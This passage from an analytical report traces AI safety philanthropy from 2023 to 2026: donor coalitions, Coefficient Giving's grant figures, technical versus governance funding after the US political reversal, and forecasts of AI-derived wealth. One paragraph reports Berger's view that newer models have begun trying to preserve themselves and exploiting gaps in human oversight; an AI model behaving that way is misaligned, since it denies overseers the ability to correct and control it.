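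There are also few independent cases. The 2023 and 2025 commitments came partly from the same donors, since six foundations belong to both coalitions. The date of the 2023 commitment may also reflect Harris's schedule more than when each foundation chose to act.

Some donors now support work on both sets of concerns. Packard, a member of both coalitions, has also given to Horizon and to the Safe AI Forum's dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. Brookings had hosted one of Horizon's first fellows before receiving $2 million from MacArthur. MacArthur also gave the think tank New America $1 million for an international dialogue and related work on AI and geopolitics, a subject close to the Safe AI Forum's.

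The groups have begun to campaign together too. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a declaration of 33 principles for "pro-human" AI. Its individual supporters include Kubzansky, and its supporting organisations include the AFL-CIO's technology institute, an Omidyar grantee (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). The principles cover human control and concentrated power, as an existential-risk funder might want, but also children's emotional attachment to chatbots. Another principle would require an AI system that does the work of a doctor or lawyer to meet that profession's duties to clients (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*).

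Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute then joined the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which coordinates policy work in American states, in Washington and abroad. The coalition launched on 15 September 2026, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Its members include Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Membership does not mean that Omidyar funds the institute's work or accepts its view of extinction. But if the two now plan campaigns together, increases in both their budgets after the launch would be poor evidence that each responded to events independently.

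## What happened to the funding after governments' interest in safety fell?

Funding in the year after ChatGPT's release is hard to explain because politicians took up AI just as FTX failed, Meta's shares recovered and the models improved. The possible causes are easier to separate from mid-2024, when AI kept improving and AI companies kept rising in value, but several governments lost interest in safety. If political opportunity had driven the spending, governance grants should then have fallen, moved to places where politics was still favourable, or at least grown more slowly than grants for technical research, which doesn't depend on legislators' support.

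A funder could also react to a defeat by spending more to win the next vote, much as Omidyar Network did when Congress was slow to legislate. Continued growth in funding would count against the simple idea that donors pay for policy work only while governments are interested, but it would not prove that politics was irrelevant.

### The political reversal

In 2023, senators held a series of "AI Insight Forums" with executives and researchers, and Chuck Schumer set out a framework for legislation, but Congress passed no significant AI law in 2024. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

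Three weeks later France hosted the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, renamed the AI Action Summit. Safety had little room on the agenda, and neither America nor Britain signed the closing declaration. That month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June America's institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes continued to test models, though their emphasis had changed.

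Governments' interest in safety fell mainly in the United States, and even there the decline was incomplete. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. California passed SB 53 in 2025. Donors who wanted to influence AI rules could still do so in Brussels and Sacramento, so redirecting their funding is as plausible a response as cutting it.

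In Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, Berger wrote that there had been less appetite for AI safety policy than in 2023, and called progress on policy "disappointing". He thought technical research had become more fruitful over the same period, because better models had begun to show some of the behaviour that researchers had long predicted, such as trying to preserve themselves or exploiting gaps in human oversight. He considered this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, but researchers could now test their predictions and possible remedies on real systems, and he expected the returns to such work to keep growing.

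So the largest funder believed that one kind of work had become less promising and the other more promising. It did not announce a cut to governance funding, and it was about to hire a director of government relations.

### Technical grants grew faster

Coefficient Giving's later figures allow a rough comparison of the two years.

| Coefficient's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
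|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 |
| Rest of the AI total | $122 million | $194 million | 1.6 |
| AI total | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | 2.2 |

Funding for technical research rose from 27% to 45% of the AI total and accounted for $111 million of the $183 million increase. At first sight, this fits the political explanation.

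The second row is uncertain because it comes from subtracting a figure in one document from a total in another, and the two may define "technical" differently. The remainder includes training programmes, so it is not all governance funding, and it may leave out governance grants altogether.

The governance team directed over $140 million in 2025. If the total includes its grants, governance funding was at most $122 million in 2024, so it grew by at least 15% in the year after the reversal. If the total excludes them, nobody outside Coefficient can tell whether governance funding rose or fell.

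Technical grants also started from an unusually low base. Berger admitted in the review that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand them, partly because it had trouble hiring senior people and partly because earlier technical grants had disappointed it. It failed to find an experienced outsider to run the programme, and in late 2024 it gave the job to Peter Favaloro, who was already on the staff. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back, but said that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund.

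The low base in 2024 could explain nearly the whole gap between the two rows, without any effect from politics. If the staff shortage halved technical grants that year, a fully staffed team would have given $92 million. Growth to $157 million would then have been by a factor of 1.7, almost the same as for the rest of the AI total. The halving is only an assumption.

The technical team also pointed to research to explain 2025. According to Coefficient Giving, the team concluded early that year that the field no longer lacked useful lines of inquiry but was short of money and people. It then published a detailed call for proposals, simplified the approval process and made more than 200 grants. The call initially aimed to give away at least $40 million.

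Biosecurity grants grew 2.2 times in 2025 and AI grants grew 2.1 times, even though biosecurity had no equivalent of the Bletchley and Paris summits, which raised and then lowered hopes for AI. SFF's AI grants and Longview's total giving also more than doubled that year. Growth this widespread is easier to explain by donors having more money, or being more willing to spend it, than by events in AI policy. However, the biosecurity sums are small, and fear that AI will help people make biological weapons may also have increased them.

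### Did governance money change direction?

Open Philanthropy kept funding policy research. According to Good Ventures, its largest grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) came in April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the executive order. Oxford's AI governance programme received its four-year grant in March. GovAI received grants in February, May and June, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) lists the June grant at $2.8 million.

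IAPS received a general support grant, so it can study international agreements when Congress isn't interested in regulation and return to American law later without asking for a new grant. The grantees could therefore change direction without the change appearing in the funder's records.

The records do show one change, an increase in funding for monitoring. In the sample of 35 later governance grants, about $21 million of the $22 million for monitoring dates from 2025, with $10.9 million going to OpenMined in June and $10 million to RAND's Canary project in September. Tests of AI systems are useful to companies, researchers and foreign governments even if Congress passes no laws, so a funder disappointed by policy might well prefer to fund them.

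Two grants are weak evidence of a trend, although the timing fits. Donors had begun raising money for Canary in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Better models also made testing more urgent regardless of politics, so AI progress could explain the two grants equally well.

### Why spending surged in 2026

Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, who oversees its work on AI and biosecurity, has explained the much larger increase in 2026. Neither of the two main reasons Coefficient gave was a political opportunity.

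One was that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. Oehlsen's expectations had shifted because of rapid progress, AI agents that write software, the unprecedented growth of AI companies' revenue, and her daily use of the technology. Berger had reported a similar change in March. He had been sceptical of his colleagues' concern about AI for much of his career, and had started each recent year half expecting progress to slow. By 2026 he expected rapid progress to continue by default, though he noted that bubbles also form when people extrapolate in this way.

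Donors who expect transformative AI sooner can spend more each year without having more money to give. If a donor planned to spend $4 billion on AI risk evenly over 20 years, that would be $200 million a year, ignoring investment returns. If the donor then decided that only the next four years mattered, it would be $1 billion a year. Coefficient has not gone that far, since Oehlsen thinks most of its grants would be worthwhile even if transformative AI took much longer. But a partial shift toward spending sooner could account for a large increase.

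The other reason was that Coefficient expected many new donors, made rich by AI, to enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient wanted them to grow before the new money arrived. A think tank of ten people cannot use $50 million well in the first year, but one that has already grown to 60 might.

The logarithmic rule that Open Philanthropy uses for its budgets leads to the same conclusion. If total spending on a field is $1 billion this year and will be $4 billion in 2028, the next dollar is worth

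k ÷ 1 billion now, and k ÷ 4 billion in 2028,

so a dollar spent now does four times as much good. A funder who believes the forecast should bring its spending forward.

In 2022 the same organisation had learned that it would have far less money because of FTX's collapse, and had also concluded that it should spend more. The two conclusions are compatible, because the collapse made money scarcer in every later year, while the new fortunes would make it plentiful later but leave it scarce now. Still, if both bad and good financial news are treated as reasons to expand, that reasoning is easy to use to justify a decision already made on other grounds.

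FTX also shows the risk of relying on money that has not arrived. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One cited an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the companies' employees have much of their wealth tied to AI, so old and new donors could lose money at the same time.

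One reply was that money for AI safety would matter less after a crash, because AI would presumably be advancing more slowly. That seems right if the crash happens because the technology stalls, but not if investors lose money for another reason, such as a government shutting down one company in favour of a rival. In that case the danger would be as great as before, and organisations that had tripled their staff in expectation of new donations would have to start laying people off.

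### Too few people to give the money away

Coefficient said staff time was the main limit on what it could achieve. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that only 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If grants totaled $1 billion a year, each person would handle between $17 million and $33 million. Hazell spent about 20 minutes on the estimate, which excludes managers and advisers. Including them would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90 people.

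Hazell, who had just left Coefficient's governance team after two and a half years, had regularly seen promising proposals rejected or delayed too long because nobody had time to assess them. The team closed its public call for proposals to free staff for other work. Coefficient planned to hire about 70 people across all its causes in 2026, but some candidates for AI posts could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company.

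Some people in the field doubt that a shortage of staff is what limits grantmaking. Several established safety groups could each absorb another $10 million, and SFF's part-time recommenders choose recipients after a month or two of work. Coefficient's governance staff have answered that some of these groups want money from other donors, some have recently received a grant, and others are still waiting for someone to investigate them. The staff also wanted to use much of any additional staff time to identify gaps and recruit founders to fill them, which takes far longer per dollar than responding to applications.

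A staff shortage matters to the political explanation because a funder without enough staff may spend less in a given year than it wants to. Governance grants could have grown slowly in 2025 because the governance team was overworked, even if its enthusiasm for policy had not changed.

It also favours very large grants, which take less work per dollar. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution is slightly more than the total its technical team gave to over 200 projects in 2025. The announcement of the 2026 expansion names four AI grants, worth about $308 million together. Three, worth $240 million, are for technical research or for drawing researchers into it, and the fourth is $68 million for Epoch AI. These grants are only weak evidence that the surge has favoured technical work, because Coefficient presumably chose them as good examples rather than as a representative sample.

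### A new team for American policy

Coefficient nevertheless expanded its policy work. Caleb Watney, who took over its work on American AI policy in July 2026, also oversees government relations and the Abundance & Growth Fund, which supports faster innovation and more home building.

Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* invited applications for a founding team in Washington until 2 August. Each grantmaker would direct tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes much more, and earn $189,000 to $280,000, including pension contributions. If Watney hired four people who each directed $25 million a year, the team would direct $100 million a year, about 70% of the entire governance team's total for 2025. These figures are only illustrative because Coefficient has not published a budget or the number of posts.

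The advertisement appears to reflect the experience of 2025. It is for people who know how to win support from both parties for AI rules, so that the rules outlast a change of government. Biden's executive order lacked that support. Watney also wanted philanthropy to provide "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate them, which is close to Open Philanthropy's reason for founding CSET in 2019.

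Putting AI policy under the same manager as a fund for faster growth may help with politicians who see safety advocates as enemies of technology. Advocates of a halt to AI development may conclude that they should look for money elsewhere. Coefficient created this team even though its chief executive had few recent policy successes to point to, so the loss of opportunity clearly did not stop it from investing.

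### Money given and money forecast

Reports on the wealth created by AI often list grants, pledges and guesses together. The sums below also range from money already committed to estimates of what people may decide to donate.

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, AI, August 2026 | $352 million | Committed |
| Longview, AI, 2018 to June 2026 | $266 million | Reported as moved |
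| Coefficient, AI, all of 2026 | over $1 billion | Forecast, partly committed |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the listing price | Pledged |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, or $75 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation | Planned |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% stake, about $130 billion in October 2026 | Owned, mostly not given away |
| All new giving from AI wealth | about $37 billion a year | Modelled |

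Only the first two rows describe money that a funder has clearly paid out or has promised to particular recipients. None of the rows is limited to governance.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity, so the value of the pledge moves with the share price. At a valuation of $1 trillion, it would be worth about $75 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The company encourages them to give by matching their gifts of shares, but they may choose other causes. Charities for global health, poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same money.

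Anthropic's own fund is less certain. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) noted that it still needed shareholders' approval after the listing. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company has suggested using the fund for workers harmed by AI and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political gifts. The fund could probably pay a think tank to study a bill, but not pay for a campaign to pass it.

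The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake in OpenAI, which potentially makes it one of the largest charities in the world. It can also appoint OpenAI's board, so a governance group that took its money would face a conflict of interest. Berger told Smith that one of the foundation's main areas is "AI resilience", where its work overlaps with Coefficient's. The foundation had also hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on using AI against disease, but neither fact shows how much it will spend on policy.

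Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the $37 billion by assuming that AI fortunes create about $370 billion in charitable assets and that donors spend 10% of those assets each year. If they spent 5%, roughly the legal minimum for American private foundations, the figure would be about $18.5 billion. Berger rounded the estimate up to about $40 billion in September, and Stan stressed that it was a projection and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how large it might itself become.

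Even 1% of $37 billion would give AI governance $370 million a year, more than two and a half times what Coefficient's governance team directed in 2025. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

### A second opening in 2026

Governments began paying attention to dangerous AI again in 2026. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models and restrict their sale (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The Commission may soon investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. In September America and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

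In October a new American government body, the Super Intelligence Force, met for the first time. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, it commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity and biosecurity and the risk of losing control of models, and asked an official to set up a way to report incidents. Incident reporting was one of the 12 policies Muehlhauser had proposed in April 2023.

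It is too early to know whether governance grants followed. Coefficient's public records often lag by months, so many autumn grants will not appear until 2027. Its August commitments came before the American and Chinese announcements, and it had recruited Watney by early July. Even if the new team makes large grants in 2027, it will have made its first plans before most of this second opening, just as the money for Horizon came before the first.

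One clear example of new governance money that autumn was a call for proposals from Macroscopic Ventures and the Astralis Foundation, a young funder that Hazell joined after leaving Coefficient. The call asked what countries other than America and China can do to make AI safer. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million, and warned that these countries were running out of time to act. Its subjects include providing neutral parties to verify agreements, which would be useful if the American and Chinese talks led to one. But the sum is about 1% of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI that year, and the call is based on the importance of these countries, not on the September announcement.

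Donors may also have responded through campaign spending, which grant records do not capture. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported a surge in this spending before the November elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It received no new donations in the quarter before the October filing, while committees that favour safety rules became a major source of money. Donors who think new laws are within reach would be expected to spend this way, although both sides would have spent heavily in an election year anyway.
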